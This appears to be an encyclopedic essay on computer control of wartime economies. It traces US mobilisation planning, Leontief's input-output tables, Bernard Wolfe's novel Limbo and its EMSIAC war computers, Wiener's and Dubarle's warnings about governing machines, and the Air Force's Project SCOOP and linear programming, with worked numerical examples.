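# Automated central control of wartime logistics and industry in fiction and policy

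## Why a war economy seemed to need one controller

Automated central control of a war economy is the idea that a computing system could direct a nation's transport, production and supply in wartime. Novelists took up the idea in the early Cold War, usually setting it in a nuclear war. Over the same decades, American and Soviet planners built or proposed computing systems to do parts of the job. Here, a controller is any computing system, real or imagined, that plays a central part in directing a war economy.

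In both world wars, and again during the Korean War, the United States government tried to direct much of American industry from Washington. Officials used paper forms and committees to manage mobilisation, the work of turning a nation's people, industry and transport over to the needs of war. Their difficulties largely explain why using a machine later looked attractive.

### Too many orders

During the First World War the War Industries Board set production quotas and allocated raw materials. But as Bell recounts in *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history of American mobilisation law, it could not set prices, stop strikes or keep the Army and the Navy from competing with each other. Its head, the financier Bernard Baruch, concluded that the next war would need a single all-powerful bureau under one executive, with prices frozen. President Franklin Roosevelt disliked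 the idea. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) quotes his view that the country had no need of a "Poobah, Czar, or Akoond of Swat".

After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt gave way in part and created the War Production Board under Donald Nelson, a former purchasing executive at Sears. The Board inherited a system in which a government agency gave each military contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to fill the higher-rated contracts first. But no official wanted the blame for a late project, so nearly everything got the top rating, A-1. Officials then split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ratings still. People at the time called a top rating a "hunting licence" because it let a firm look for steel but didn't guarantee that it would get any.

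*Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's official history (1946), gives figures showing that the armed services planned to buy more than the economy could make. In January 1942 the Board's staff added up the services' planned purchases for that year and got about $60 billion, but estimated that the economy could make at most about $40 billion. Industry beat that estimate by 10 per cent and still fell far short of the plans. The plans for 1943 came to $115 billion, which the Board's Planning Committee judged impossible.

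According to the official history, an impossible production target does harm because every contractor starts work, hires, and orders parts, and each takes materials that another contractor needs in order to finish. Easy items run ahead of schedule while the hard items that go with them fall behind. Some shipyards held steel that they could not use for eighteen months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels against submarines. The Planning Committee blamed the lack of "a careful, unified control".

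Putting a powerful official in charge of each scarce commodity did not coordinate the war economy as a whole. The Rubber Director pushed hard to get synthetic-rubber plants built, and they competed for components with aircraft and escort ships. With several such officials, the original conflict over resources could recur at a higher level.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The Board first tried to allot materials plant by plant. Under its Production Requirements Plan, some 10,000 larger contractors reported their needs and stocks to officials in Washington, who told each one what it could buy. Large industrialists and the Army called the scheme unworkable. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who became a vice chairman of the Board in September 1942, replaced it with the Controlled Materials Plan. He announced the new plan that November, and it took full effect in July 1943.

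Eberstadt proposed controlling the war economy by rationing just three metals: steel, copper and aluminium. Almost every weapon contained at least one of them, so a military service that received less steel would have to cut its programme, which would reduce its demand for labour and everything else.

Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* describes two streams of paperwork in the plan. The first carried requirements up to the War Production Board. A subcontractor wrote a bill of materials, which listed how much of each metal it needed to make one unit of its product. The Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) required the subcontractor to include scrap in these amounts and to state, on request, how many months it needed to complete the product after the metal was delivered. The main contractor added its own needs and sent the total to a claimant agency, a government body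 that represented a group of users. There were seven such agencies at first, including the War Department, the Navy Department and an Office of Civilian Supply. Each calculated the requirements of its whole programme and sent the figure to the Board.

The Board's Requirements Committee then compared these claims with the metal it expected the mills to produce, and cut them. Each agency then divided its allotment among its main contractors, who divided theirs among subcontractors. Every order carried an allotment number down to the mill, which treated the number as a ration ticket. Cheating carried a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

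According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel for the last quarter of 1943, and the Board expected a supply of 15.4 million. It allotted about 16.7 million, possibly to keep pressure on the mills. The agencies passed on only 15.9 million to their contractors, so some of their original request had been padding.

The most famous American exercise in central planning was less centralised than the scheme before it. The Board decided how much metal each agency got and left the agencies and their contractors to decide nearly everything else. Even allocating metal took a great deal of labour. Gropman counts thirteen categories of carbon steel alone and puts the Board's staff at 18,000 by mid-1942, before the plan existed. A shipyard could have all its steel and still lack valves or motors, so from February 1943 the Board also had to schedule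 production of critical components.

The Board also could not count on honest figures. The office that allocated certain aluminium shapes to aircraft makers overstated its needs, received less than it had claimed, and for two quarters did not cut aircraft production to match. Landon-Lane and Rockoff take this case from an earlier history, which called the practice a "double set of books". Any controller, human or mechanical, that depends on claims from the people it rations runs the same risk.

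In *The Struggle for Survival* (1951), Eliot Janeway credited the plan with winning the war of production, and most historians followed him. He compared annual munitions output, which rose from a little over $30 billion in 1942, without the plan, to almost $60 billion in 1943, with it. Landon-Lane and Rockoff looked at the monthly figures instead and found that munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak by July 1943, when the plan became compulsory. Their statistical tests showed that growth in total output sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943, with no acceleration when the plan began. They compare the mobilisation to a gold rush, in which high profits and wages drew firms and workers into munitions faster than any office could have directed them there.

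This argument seems hard to answer on the plan itself, but it leaves open how much the programme cuts of 1942 helped, since the Board pressed for those before the plan took effect. In 1951, though, planners had Janeway's account, in which central allocation had rescued the war economy, and a new war gave them a chance to try it again.

Congress had passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, giving President Harry Truman wide powers over contracts, materials, wages and prices. Truman put an Office of Defense Mobilization over nineteen separate agencies, and in 1951 the office revived the Controlled Materials Plan. The results were mixed. *Red gold* (Dorn, 2024) shows how a worldwide copper shortage undid part of the work, because American planners could ration copper at home but could not get other countries to accept a strong system for sharing it.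 Labour was a harder limit, because no allotment table could prevent a strike. When steelworkers threatened to strike in April 1952, Truman seized the mills. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so, and the 53-day strike that followed reduced steel output by about 20 million tons, according to the estimate Bell reports.

### The input-output table

The Controlled Materials Plan traced metal through the economy by having every firm list what it needed. The economist Wassily Leontief had found a way to calculate much the same thing from statistics. His input-output tables show how much each industry needs from every other to make one unit of its product.

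Take an economy with two industries.

| Needed to make one unit of | Steel | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Transport | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Making a unit of steel takes 0.1 units of steel (in the mill's own machinery, say) and 0.2 units of transport. Providing a unit of transport takes 0.3 units of steel and 0.1 units of transport. Suppose final users, such as the army and households, must receive 60 units of steel and 30 units of transport. How much must each industry produce?

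More than 60 and 30, clearly, because making those amounts uses up steel and transport along the way. The first round of inputs comes to 15 more units of each. Producing these takes another 6 of steel and 4.5 of transport, and so on, in ever smaller rounds. Two equations give the end of the process at once. Write *S* for total steel and *T* for total transport:

*S* = 0.1*S* + 0.3*T* + 60

*T* = 0.2*S* + 0.1*T* + 30

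Each line sets total output equal to what the two industries use plus what final users receive. The solution is *S* = 84 and *T* = 52. To check it, put the numbers back:

0.1 × 84 + 0.3 × 52 + 60 = 8.4 + 15.6 + 60 = 84

0.2 × 84 + 0.1 × 52 + 30 = 16.8 + 5.2 + 30 = 52

The equations can also be solved once for every possible demand. Each extra unit of steel for final users requires 1.2 units of steel output and about 0.27 of transport, and each extra unit of transport requires 0.4 of steel and 1.2 of transport. A planner can use these four numbers to calculate production levels for any new list of demands.

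Real tables were much larger. Leontief's first ones, for 1919 and 1929, had 44 sectors. During the Second World War the Bureau of Labor Statistics built one for 1939 with his help, and *The Leontief-BLS partnership* (Kohli 2001) describes how the government first used it. In 1944 the War Production Board asked what would happen to employment when war orders stopped. At about the same time the Bureau made a 20-sector table for Germany, which the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, used to look for ways to cripple the German economy.

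The method also produced a successful forecast. Many people expected a glut of steel after the war, but the Bureau calculated that full employment in 1950 would require at least 98 million tons of steel ingots. Actual output that year, with the mills at capacity, was 96.8 million tons, according to *Input-Output Economics* (Leontief, 1951). One good forecast does not prove a method, and this one depended on assumptions about demand that the table could not supply. The Bureau's economists claimed only to work out "the logical consequences of these assumptions".

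The table gives the output that a set of demands requires, but not whether the mills can produce that much. It also has no objective, which is a rule for ranking feasible plans. Linear programming can deal with both problems, and Project SCOOP, the US Air Force's attempt to mechanise war planning, tried to use it. The input figures are also years old by the time a table is ready. The 1939 table was not finished until 1944, and Leontief thought that one for 1953 could not appear before 1957.

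The arithmetic was another obstacle. A computer of about 1950 could solve a table of a few dozen industries in days. Leontief reports that a general solution with 42 sectors took 56 hours on Harvard University's Mark II. The work grows with the cube of the number of sectors, so the 500-sector table that the Bureau had just finished for 1947, partly with Air Force money, would have taken the same machine more than ten years. Faster machines were on the way, and the armed services were paying for much of their development. Flamm notes in *Military Roots* that the first commercial computers copied or adapted machines built for military users.

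The Defense Department stopped paying for the tables in 1953, and the Bureau's work on them ended the next year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *100 Years, the Centennial of the Survey of Current Business* (2020) attributes this to the anti-communist mood of the time, when many politicians and economists distrusted a tool they associated with Soviet planning. The government resumed work on the tables in 1959.

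### From more production to a damaged economy

During the Second World War, American factories were intact, and planners had to get as many weapons out of them as possible. Soviet hydrogen bomb tests in the early 1950s made a different kind of war likely, one that might destroy many American cities on its first day. The planners' new task was to manage the post-attack economy, meaning whatever production, transport and supply remained after a nuclear attack.

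Collier and Lakoff, in *System Vulnerability and the Problem of National Survival*, trace this change through hearings that a U.S. House committee held in 1956. The consultant William Stead testified that officials must "learn how to manage that damaged economy". The old methods were poorly suited to that task. The Controlled Materials Plan had taken eight months to bring into full operation, and it relied on firms to report their needs. After an attack, many of those firms and the offices that read their reports might be gone, and survivors could not wait eight months for food and fuel.

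Computers were therefore appealing because they could store the facts in advance and work through many hypothetical attacks. By 1956 the Office of Defense Mobilization had recorded the location, shipments and employment of about 20,000 factories on magnetic tape, along with the 400 largest power stations and the population of 25,000 places. Its staff could choose a pattern of bombs and use machines such as the Univac, an early commercial computer, to estimate the damage and casualties.

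Arthur Flemming, the head of the office, admitted to Congress that his staff could not estimate production after an attack. They could count the factories that would be destroyed, but a surviving factory might depend on a supplier that had not survived. Walmer Strope, an analyst at a naval laboratory, gave the committee a simple example. A dry dock for ship repair might withstand a blast of fifty pounds per square inch, but its extra strength would be worthless if it relied on a power plant that would fail at five.

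Strope's dock example is like the two-industry table with one industry bombed. To work out what the economy could still produce, planners had to combine damage estimates with the links between industries across the whole country. PARM, a computer model for managing the economy after a nuclear attack, was an attempt to do this.

Congress also favoured dispersal, which needed no computer. In 1956 it wrote into the Defense Production Act the principle that new defence plants should be spread across the country. Dispersal makes any one bomb less damaging, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to share out the remaining fuel.

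### Calculate, advise, order

Saying that a computer "runs" an economy can refer to any of three degrees of delegation. The computer calculates when it works out the consequences of choices that people have made or might make, advises when it recommends a plan, and orders when it issues instructions that people carry out.

People handled calculation, advice and orders at the War Production Board. Statisticians added up the claims and compared them with supply. The Requirements Committee's role was advisory, because the plan's rules defined a committee decision as the decision of its chairman, the Board's vice chairman, who could listen to the members and then overrule them. The Board issued orders as production directives, which specified what a mill had to make or ship. The input-output table, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics used it, could replace only the statisticians.

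The degrees differ most in who can refuse. An official who dislikes a calculation can change the assumptions, and one who dislikes a recommendation can reject it. People who receive an order can only obey, evade or resist it, as the aircraft office did with its aluminium and the steelworkers did with their strike. In practice, advice may differ little from an order. If a plan covers thousands of products and someone must act on it by evening, the official with the right to reject it may be unable to tell whether it is any good.

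## Limbo (1952), a novel in which two computers run the Third World War

In Bernard Wolfe's novel *Limbo* (1952), America and Russia each let a computer run its side of a nuclear war. Both computers are called EMSIAC, and they print orders for soldiers to carry out rather than advising the generals.

The main story takes place in 1990. Its hero, Dr Martine, is a brain surgeon who deserted from the war in 1972 and has lived on an uncharted island ever since. He comes home to find both EMSIACs gone and a pacifist movement, Immob, in power. The movement began when survivors took seriously a joke in the diary he left behind, in which he suggested that people with a taste for suffering might skip the war and volunteer for the amputations. Men now give up their arms and legs so that they cannot fight, and many then put on artificial limbs stronger than the originals.

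Wolfe did not mean *Limbo* as a forecast. In an afterword quoted in *Bernard Wolfe's Limbo* (Laz, 2012), he calls all such writing satire on the present and admits that he hasn't "the slightest idea" what 1990 will look like. How the computers arose and failed still matters, because the novel's argument about blame depends on it.

### From chess to war

Wolfe took the name EMSIAC from ENIAC, the American military computer that the public first saw in 1946. In the diary, which Ryder quotes in *EMSIAC Wars* (2020), "games specialists" turn ENIAC into a chess champion and then move on to military strategy, a problem they have solved by the mid-1960s.

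Wolfe's short story *Self Portrait* (1951), a forerunner of the novel, is set in 1959 at an institute for cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. One of the staff, Len Ellsom, gets drunk and tells his colleague Oliver Parks what the institute's secret department is for. He says the work began when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a mathematical theory of games. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, saw that a machine could use the theory to play decent chess, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories set out to build one.

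So far Ellsom is describing real people and, roughly, real events. Shannon published a paper in 1950 on programming a computer for chess, and he listed simplified military decisions among the possible uses of the method. Wolfe invented the rest, in which the machine beats the world champion in every game for four hours in 1955 while senior officers from Washington watch. The officers decide that modern war is a kind of chess too complicated for any number of human brains, and they order a bigger machine to oversee first a manoeuvre, then perhaps a campaign, and ultimately perhaps a global war.

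Ellsom says that every unit on every front will send reports to the machine, which will revise its strategy from moment to moment and send tactical orders back. The Controlled Materials Plan also took in reports and sent out orders, but it had a committee chairman at the top who could change the decisions, and Ellsom mentions nobody in that position.

He finds the chess machine terrifying because he plays badly and has helped build something that can do what his own brain cannot. Parks tells him that whatever the machine does is "only an extension of you". Wolfe portrays Parks as a fool, but the novel goes on to defend this claim.

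### Orders on ticker tape

In *Limbo* the orders arrive on ticker tape, a paper strip from a telegraph printer. Similar images were circulating at the time, and Ryder points to a *Time* cover of January 1950 that showed a computer as a naval officer, reading tape and giving commands. Martine's medical unit, somewhere in Africa, gets its orders from a clattering printer, while on the other side of the world a second EMSIAC sends orders to all the enemy's units.

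On 19 October 1972 Martine steals a plane. EMSIAC orders him to desist through the onboard printer, which he smashes, but the computer is also flying the aircraft back to base through a direct link. Seed (1997), in *Deconstructing the Body Politic in Bernard Wolfe's Limbo*, calls the aircraft a "roboplane" and notes that Martine has to cut the cables that connect it to the central computer. Martine gets away just before bombs fall on the base.

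A printed order from EMSIAC has no effect until somebody reads it and acts, so a soldier can disobey by doing nothing, though punishment may follow. Through the cable, EMSIAC can act without anyone on board agreeing or carrying out an order, so Martine can refuse only by breaking the equipment.

### How much of the war economy EMSIAC runs

EMSIAC certainly commands the fighting. Laz writes that it makes all military decisions on both sides, and the diary's description of orders going out to every unit is consistent with that.

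EMSIAC's control of transport, production and supply is much less definite. The best evidence is a passage in the diary about "robotized industry, robotized culture, robotized war", with EMSIAC ruling over "the whole shebang". Taken literally, this puts the factories under the machine. Seed quotes another passage that supports this reading, in which Russia and America became identical while preparing to fight each other, each a wholly bureaucratic war machine under a computer that Wolfe calls "the super-bureaucrat of them all". Seed traces the idea to James Burnham's *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), which predicted that a few giant administrative states would absorb the smaller nations. It is hard to imagine such a state mobilising without central control of industry.

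These passages characterise the machine's rule but do not describe how it works, such as whether EMSIAC sets a steel mill's output, routes a train or chooses between fuel for tanks and fuel for tractors. Ryder, whose subject is the two computers, describes no scene of that sort and remarks that Wolfe gives the computer-driven war relatively little attention. *Self Portrait* has one passing reference to supply. Ellsom imagines two countries pooling their best "logistics geniuses" along with their mathematicians and strategists, then corrects himself and says they would pool their robot brains. So he assumes the machine would absorb logistics, but Wolfe does not elaborate.

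Industrial control appears more concretely in the peace that follows. A factory complex that Wolfe describes as "whole cities run together" lies under the postwar capital, Los Alamos. A reasoning machine watches over it, and its small workforce is mostly black. Seed finds an implied link to military production. But the EMSIACs no longer exist by then, so while they clearly command armed forces, their control of the economy behind those forces is only implied.

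### Why the second machine stops

In Seed's summary, the war ends because each side bombs its own computer. One is evidently bombed first, since Wolfe explains why the other then stops. Each EMSIAC was "a chess player and nothing but a chess player", and it could cope with any situation as long as its opponent had statistical habits like its own. Its designers had never considered what it should do if the opponent disappeared.

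Ryder does not believe this. He objects that war isn't chess, because the two sides never have equal forces on an even board. And if the aim is to win, then when one side loses its EMSIAC, the other should win, since a side without a computer can no longer direct its army.

To test the objection, suppose a machine must choose where to attack, and each outcome has a numerical value to it.

| | Enemy masses in the north | Enemy masses in the south |
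|---|---|---|
| Attack in the north | −5 | 3 |
| Attack in the south | 2 | −1 |

A chess program of the kind Shannon described assumes that the opponent will make the best reply, and chooses the move whose worst result is least bad. If a war program used this method, and the worst result was −5 for attacking in the north and −1 for attacking in the south, it would attack in the south. It would make the same choice if the enemy's computer were destroyed, because the calculation doesn't depend on the opponent existing. The program would be more cautious than it needed to be against an army that nobody was directing, but it would keep giving orders and probably win.

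Ryder is right about the mechanics. The machine would freeze only if it took turns, as chess players do, and waited for a reply that never came. But Wolfe earlier describes a machine that works from a steady stream of reports, and its own units would keep reporting after the enemy's computer was gone.

However, Wolfe's novel supports a better point than the one he makes, about the objective the machine uses to rank its plans. Ryder assumes that EMSIAC's objective is to win the war, but Wolfe describes a machine whose objective is to play a game. When a chess opponent leaves, the game is over and there is nothing more to calculate. A war leaves prisoners, ruined cities and hungry people, and a machine with a chess player's objective has no way to rank plans for dealing with them.

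Ryder also asks why such a fragile system lasted, since each EMSIAC sits in one isolated place and its loss would stop the whole system. Ryder questions why nobody toppled the system at the beginning if one desertion could start its collapse, and why two supposedly all-knowing machines failed to protect themselves.

EMSIAC plausibly fails to protect itself because it treats war as chess, where no move captures the player, and so does not treat itself as a possible target. By the same logic, it would never bomb the other EMSIAC. This part of the story is hard to believe, because human commanders would surely have made the other machine their first target.

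*Self Portrait* suggests, through another joke, why nobody toppled the machines sooner. Ellsom's friend Steve Lundy proposes an International Mushroom Day, on which rival countries hold a ceremony and drop all their nuclear bombs on their own strategy machines. Parks, who for once has a point, replies that one country might publicly destroy its machine while hiding another, along with more bombs. EMSIAC was easy to destroy, but whichever side destroyed its own machine first might lose the war. The enemy's machine would in fact have stopped too, but nobody could have counted on that.

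Ryder suspects that Wolfe included the flaws on purpose. People in the novel build a fallible machine, obey it, and then blame it for what they did. On that reading, EMSIAC lasted as long as people followed the instructions on the tape.

### The machine as an alibi

Critics disagree about who starts the war. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that computers both triggered and governed it, and Ryder also writes that the EMSIACs lead the world into it. But in the passage that Seed quotes, Russia and America decide in 1970, in a shared delusion, that they cannot live on the same planet. That passage suggests that people chose the war that the computers then conducted.

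The difference matters because Wolfe's main subject is blame. The survivors blame EMSIAC for the war, but Martine argues in his diary that people had to invent it "in order that man could go on feeling sorry for himself". He thinks that he and everyone he knew were little EMSIACs, and that the big one only combined their small wars into a large one. When he writes that the machine "robbed" people of their decisions and "made" them slaves, the quotation marks are ironic. His colleague Helder, who turns the diary into Immob's scripture and becomes the country's leader, misses them.

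Wolfe based this on the psychoanalyst Edmund Bergler's theory that all people unconsciously seek suffering, which Ryder notes has long been discredited. The argument about alibis doesn't depend on that theory. A soldier who obeys a printed order can point to the machine, the engineers can point to the generals who set the task, and the generals can point to the calculation. They only need to want to avoid blame, as did the American officials who gave nearly every contract the top priority rating.

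*Self Portrait* shows the same habit without a computer. When security agents ask Parks about Ellsom, he reports every indiscretion he has heard, which ends Ellsom's career. "What could I do?" he writes in his journal. By Christmas he is trying to get a place in the secret department.

The events of *Limbo* bear out Martine's theory. With both computers gone, the two powers still compete for columbium, a rare metal needed for the artificial limbs. At the Olympic Games of 1990, the Eastern athletes reveal guns in their artificial arms and open fire. Helder has been stockpiling weapons too, and he strikes back at once. Martine concludes that Helder "had become EMSIAC". Wolfe arranged these events to make his point, so they illustrate the theory but are not evidence for it.

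Ryder also explains why the survivors blame EMSIAC, borrowing from the philosopher René Girard, who held that a society directs its violence at a substitute victim to spare its own members. The victim must resemble the people it stands in for, so the survivors have to give EMSIAC human qualities before they can find it guilty. Martine sees how this works while operating on a wounded bomber pilot. He reflects that the man needs something living to blame, so for the moment Martine will be his "personal EMSIAC".

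Ryder argues that armed drones reverse the situation in *Limbo*, where a machine takes the blame for people, because drone operators take the blame for a machine. Computers fly the aircraft and help to pick the targets. In his view, commanders keep a person "in the loop" mainly to have someone to blame for the result, and that person has little reason ever to refuse, having been through military training and working for an organisation that justifies its budget by killing.

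This is a useful warning about human approval as a safeguard. But Ryder goes further and concludes that there is no such thing as a "human" decision, because soldiers are programmed by training as surely as machines are by engineers. That seems too strong. Martine did refuse, and Ryder's own account of the alibi depends on the possibility, "however remote", that the operator might refuse, since nobody would accept an operator's responsibility without it.

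If everyone is a little EMSIAC, as Wolfe's theory holds, then everyone is equally guilty, and the theory fails to distinguish the people who designed the machine, or chose to give it command, from the millions who received its orders. The theory also fits soldiers who obeyed orders printed on tape better than it fits pilots, because the soldiers made a choice, even if a frightened one. When an aircraft turns round by itself, the pilot has made no choice, so "the machine did it" is partly true.

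### Wiener and Dubarle on governing machines

Wolfe named Wiener as his main source. In the novel, Wolfe calls each warring state the monster Wiener had warned was coming, and Ellsom's friend Lundy knows Wiener's books by heart.

The warning goes back to a December 1948 review of Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the newspaper *Le Monde*, in which Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar, asked whether the new science might lead to a *machine à gouverner*, a machine for governing. He imagined a device that collected information, on production and markets for instance, and worked out how a situation would most probably develop. It could treat politics as a game in the mathematical sense and calculate probabilities, without having to predict what each person would do. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every game, and could offer everybody else a choice between ruin and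 planned cooperation. Dubarle thought that Hobbes's all-powerful state, the Leviathan, would look like a joke beside it. His machine is closer to a controller of a war economy than EMSIAC is, because it starts from production figures.

Wiener quoted the review at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) and agreed that there was a danger. He thought such machines were far too crude to take control of humanity by themselves, but he feared that a group of people would use them to control everyone else, or that leaders would govern by methods as indifferent to people as if a machine had devised them. Seed quotes his phrase for the political result, a "threatening new Fascism" that would depend on the governing machine. Wiener also took up Shannon's suggestion that a chess machine might be a first step towards one that judged military situations, and observed that the theory of games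 had already impressed people in Washington. Ellsom's drunken history also moves from chess machines to military ones.

*Limbo* draws on both Dubarle and Wiener. Its all-seeing machine at the centre of the state comes from Dubarle, while the idea that the machine may be a cover for what people do to one another is closer to Wiener. Wiener also extended the word "machine" to organisations. He argued that if an army, a corporation or a government bureau uses people as cogs and levers, it makes little difference that the parts are flesh and blood.

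## Project SCOOP, the US Air Force attempt to mechanise war planning

Five years before *Limbo* appeared, the US Air Force set out to computerise part of its war planning. A small group at the Pentagon began work in June 1947 and took the name Project SCOOP (Scientific Computation of Optimum Programs) in October 1948. The economist Marshall Wood led it, with George Dantzig as chief mathematician. The group wanted a machine that would calculate everything the Air Force needed to carry out a given war plan and find the best way to allocate whatever was scarce, without giving orders itself.

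### Planning by hand

In the Air Force, "programming" meant drawing up schedules of activities, not writing code. *New Mathematical Disciplines and Research in the Wake of World War II* (Kjeldsen, 2003) quotes Dantzig's explanation that a program set the levels of training, maintenance, supply and combat so that together they never needed more equipment than was available, and so that each item was ready when an activity needed it. For example, a bomber group due to fly in June needs crews who began training the previous winter, and training them takes instructors, aircraft and fuel. *Programming of Interdependent Activities* (Dantzig and Wood, 1949) applied the term to organisations of any size, up to a whole economy.

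Dantzig had spent the Second World War computing programs on desk calculators and teaching Air Force staff to do the same. When he finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 1946, the university offered him a post at $1,400 a year. His old Pentagon colleagues offered $5,900, according to SCOOP veteran Saul Gass, whose recollections appear in INFORMS's *Air Force Salutes Project SCOOP* (2007). These colleagues also challenged him to mechanise the planning, which then meant using punched-card equipment, because the group did not learn until late 1946 that electronic computers were on the way.

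Planning by hand was so slow that if commanders changed their minds late, the staff could not work out the consequences in time. Wood wrote in 1949 that he wanted machines able to do the computations for a complete Air Force program "in a few days".

Planners also had no systematic way to choose between feasible plans. Dantzig recalls in *Linear Programming* that before 1947 they never stated a broad goal explicitly, because they could not have calculated which plan served it best. Instead, those in charge issued ground rules that narrowed the choice.

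Dantzig began with Leontief's input-output table, which he greatly admired, but it described an economy in a steady state, and the Air Force wanted a plan that changed from month to month. The table also allowed only one way of making each product, whereas a military planner can often do the same thing in several ways, such as moving fuel by sea or by air. His model let the planner choose among alternative activities. By mid-1947 he had decided to replace the ground rules with an explicit objective.

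### Forty loads of food and thirty of ammunition

The result was what mathematicians now call a linear programme, the problem of finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits can be written as sums of the amounts chosen. "Linear" means that twice as many loads take twice as many trucks and are worth twice as much. Dantzig first called this "programming in a linear structure". *How Linear Programming Became Practical* (Fourer, 2021) reproduces his recollection that the economist Tjalling Koopmans suggested shortening the phrase during a walk near the beach at Santa Monica in 1948.

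Suppose a supply officer can send food or ammunition to the front.

| | One load of food | One load of ammunition | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck-hours | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Crews | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Value | 3 | 5 | |

Write *F* for loads of food and *A* for loads of ammunition. The officer wants to make 3*F* + 5*A* as large as possible, subject to two limits:

*F* + 2*A* ≤ 100 (truck-hours)

*F* + *A* ≤ 70 (crews)

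Neither amount can be negative. On a graph, the feasible plans fill a four-sided area. Because everything is linear, at least one corner of that area is as good as any plan inside it, so the officer need only compare the corners. Sending nothing is worth 0, sending 70 loads of food is worth 210, and sending 50 loads of ammunition is worth 250. The best plan is the fourth corner, 40 loads of food and 30 of ammunition, which uses all the trucks and crews and is worth 270.

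Real problems have too many corners to compare. Dantzig's favourite illustration was assigning 70 men to 70 jobs for the most benefit. There are more than 10<sup>100</sup> ways to do it, and a computer that had checked a billion every second since the Big Bang would have covered only a tiny fraction of them.

In the summer of 1947 Dantzig proposed the simplex method, which avoids most of that work. It starts at one corner, moves along an edge that improves the plan, and stops when no edge does. In the truck example it might go like this:

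1. Start with nothing sent. Ammunition has the higher value per load, so send as much of it as possible. The truck-hours run out at 50 loads, worth 250, and 20 crews are still idle.
2. Try adding food. Each load of food takes a truck-hour, which means giving up half a load of ammunition. The officer gains 3 and loses 2.5, so the exchange is worth making. Each exchange also uses half a crew more than before, so the 20 idle crews allow 40 loads of food. The plan is now 40 and 30, worth 270.
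3. Try going further. All the crews are busy, so each extra load of food now displaces a whole load of ammunition, gaining 3 and losing 5. Going back along the previous edge would lose value too. Stop.

Dantzig had earlier rejected the idea because moving around the boundary of the feasible region looked unpromising. He and his colleagues took nearly a year to realise how good it was. Around 1952, mathematicians at the National Bureau of Standards compared it with rival methods and found it clearly better.

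One of those rivals came from John von Neumann. In *Self Portrait*, Ellsom begins his story of the war machine with von Neumann's theory of games. Dantzig went to see von Neumann in October 1947 and began to explain the Air Force's activities and items. Von Neumann told him to get to the point. Dantzig wrote only the mathematics on the blackboard, in under a minute, and von Neumann said "Oh that!" and lectured him for an hour and a half. He had guessed, correctly, that a linear programme is equivalent to a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Wolfe gave one machine both the general's contest with an enemy and the quartermaster's sums about trucks, and the two problems do share their mathematics.

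Dantzig also learned about duality from von Neumann. Duality gives each limit a value, which is how much the best plan would improve if that limit were raised by one unit. In the example, one more truck-hour would add 2 to the value of the best plan and one more crew would add 1, so an officer who could ask headquarters for only one of them should ask for the truck-hour. At those values, the 100 truck-hours and 70 crews are together worth 270, the same as the plan.

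### Who sets the weights

Now suppose someone at headquarters decides a load of food is worth 6. The trucks, crews and roads are the same, but the best plan becomes 70 loads of food and no ammunition. That plan is worth 420, while the old one would be worth 390.

With ammunition valued at 5, the best plan is 40 loads of food and 30 of ammunition for any food value between 2.5 and 5. Above 5, the trucks carry no ammunition. Two officers who value food at 4.9 and 5.1 would therefore get very different plans, both correctly calculated. People choose these weights, and the simplex method provides no way to check whether they chose well.

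A linear objective gives the first load of ammunition the same value as the fiftieth, which is why it can produce a foolish-looking plan with no ammunition at all. The statistician Harold Hotelling made the general point after Dantzig's first talk on linear programming to a distinguished audience, objecting, "But we all know the world is nonlinear." While Dantzig hunted for an answer, von Neumann replied for him that Dantzig had stated his axioms, and that anyone whose problem didn't satisfy them should not use the method.

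Dantzig later admitted that Hotelling was right that the world is nonlinear, but said a planner can approximate most nonlinear relations by adding more limits. The supply officer might require at least 20 loads of ammunition. With food valued at 6 a load, the best plan would then be 50 loads of food and 20 of ammunition, worth 400. This works well enough, but the added limit is a ground rule of the kind Dantzig had set out to discard, because somebody in authority still has to choose the minimum.

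A linear programme used in this way produces a recommendation. In this example, it is easy to see why a food value of 6 removes the ammunition, but in a full-sized plan few commanders could say which weight had left their unit short. A direct order to send ammunition first would have been easier to dispute.

### Too little computer

SCOOP's first trial on a live operation was the Berlin airlift of 1948–49, when the Western allies supplied the blockaded western half of the city by air. Mary Baldwin's *Listening to Reason* (2014), an article from the college where the historian Judy Klein taught, reports that the Air Force tested SCOOP's methods on the airlift but lacked the computing capacity to optimise it. Goederle (2016), in *Erickson et al.: How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind*, a review of the book Klein wrote with five colleagues, adds that decision-makers also lacked complete information.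 They settled for "satisficing" results, meaning plans that were good enough.

Faster machines could relieve only the shortage of computing power, not the shortage of information. The Berlin airlift was also an easy case, with one destination and a cargo of mostly coal and food. Anyone planning a whole war economy would face much greater shortages of both computing power and information.

In 1948 the Air Force gave the National Bureau of Standards $400,000 to develop the SEAC, one of the first American computers to store its own program. In 1951 the SEAC took 18 hours to solve an Air Force deployment problem with 48 equations and 71 variables. A full table of coefficients for a problem that size has 3,408 entries, but the machine's internal memory held 512 words, so it must have spent much of that time working from magnetic tape.

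In June 1952 the Air Force accepted a UNIVAC I installed in the Pentagon basement. The machine could handle linear programmes of up to 250 equations and 500 variables, and staff used it for deployment and scheduling until 1958.

Alex Orden, who had directed the project's work on the SEAC, told INFORMS that the Air Force's large plans covered about 25,000 activities in 36 time stages, or about 900,000 variables. That is 1,800 times the UNIVAC's limit.

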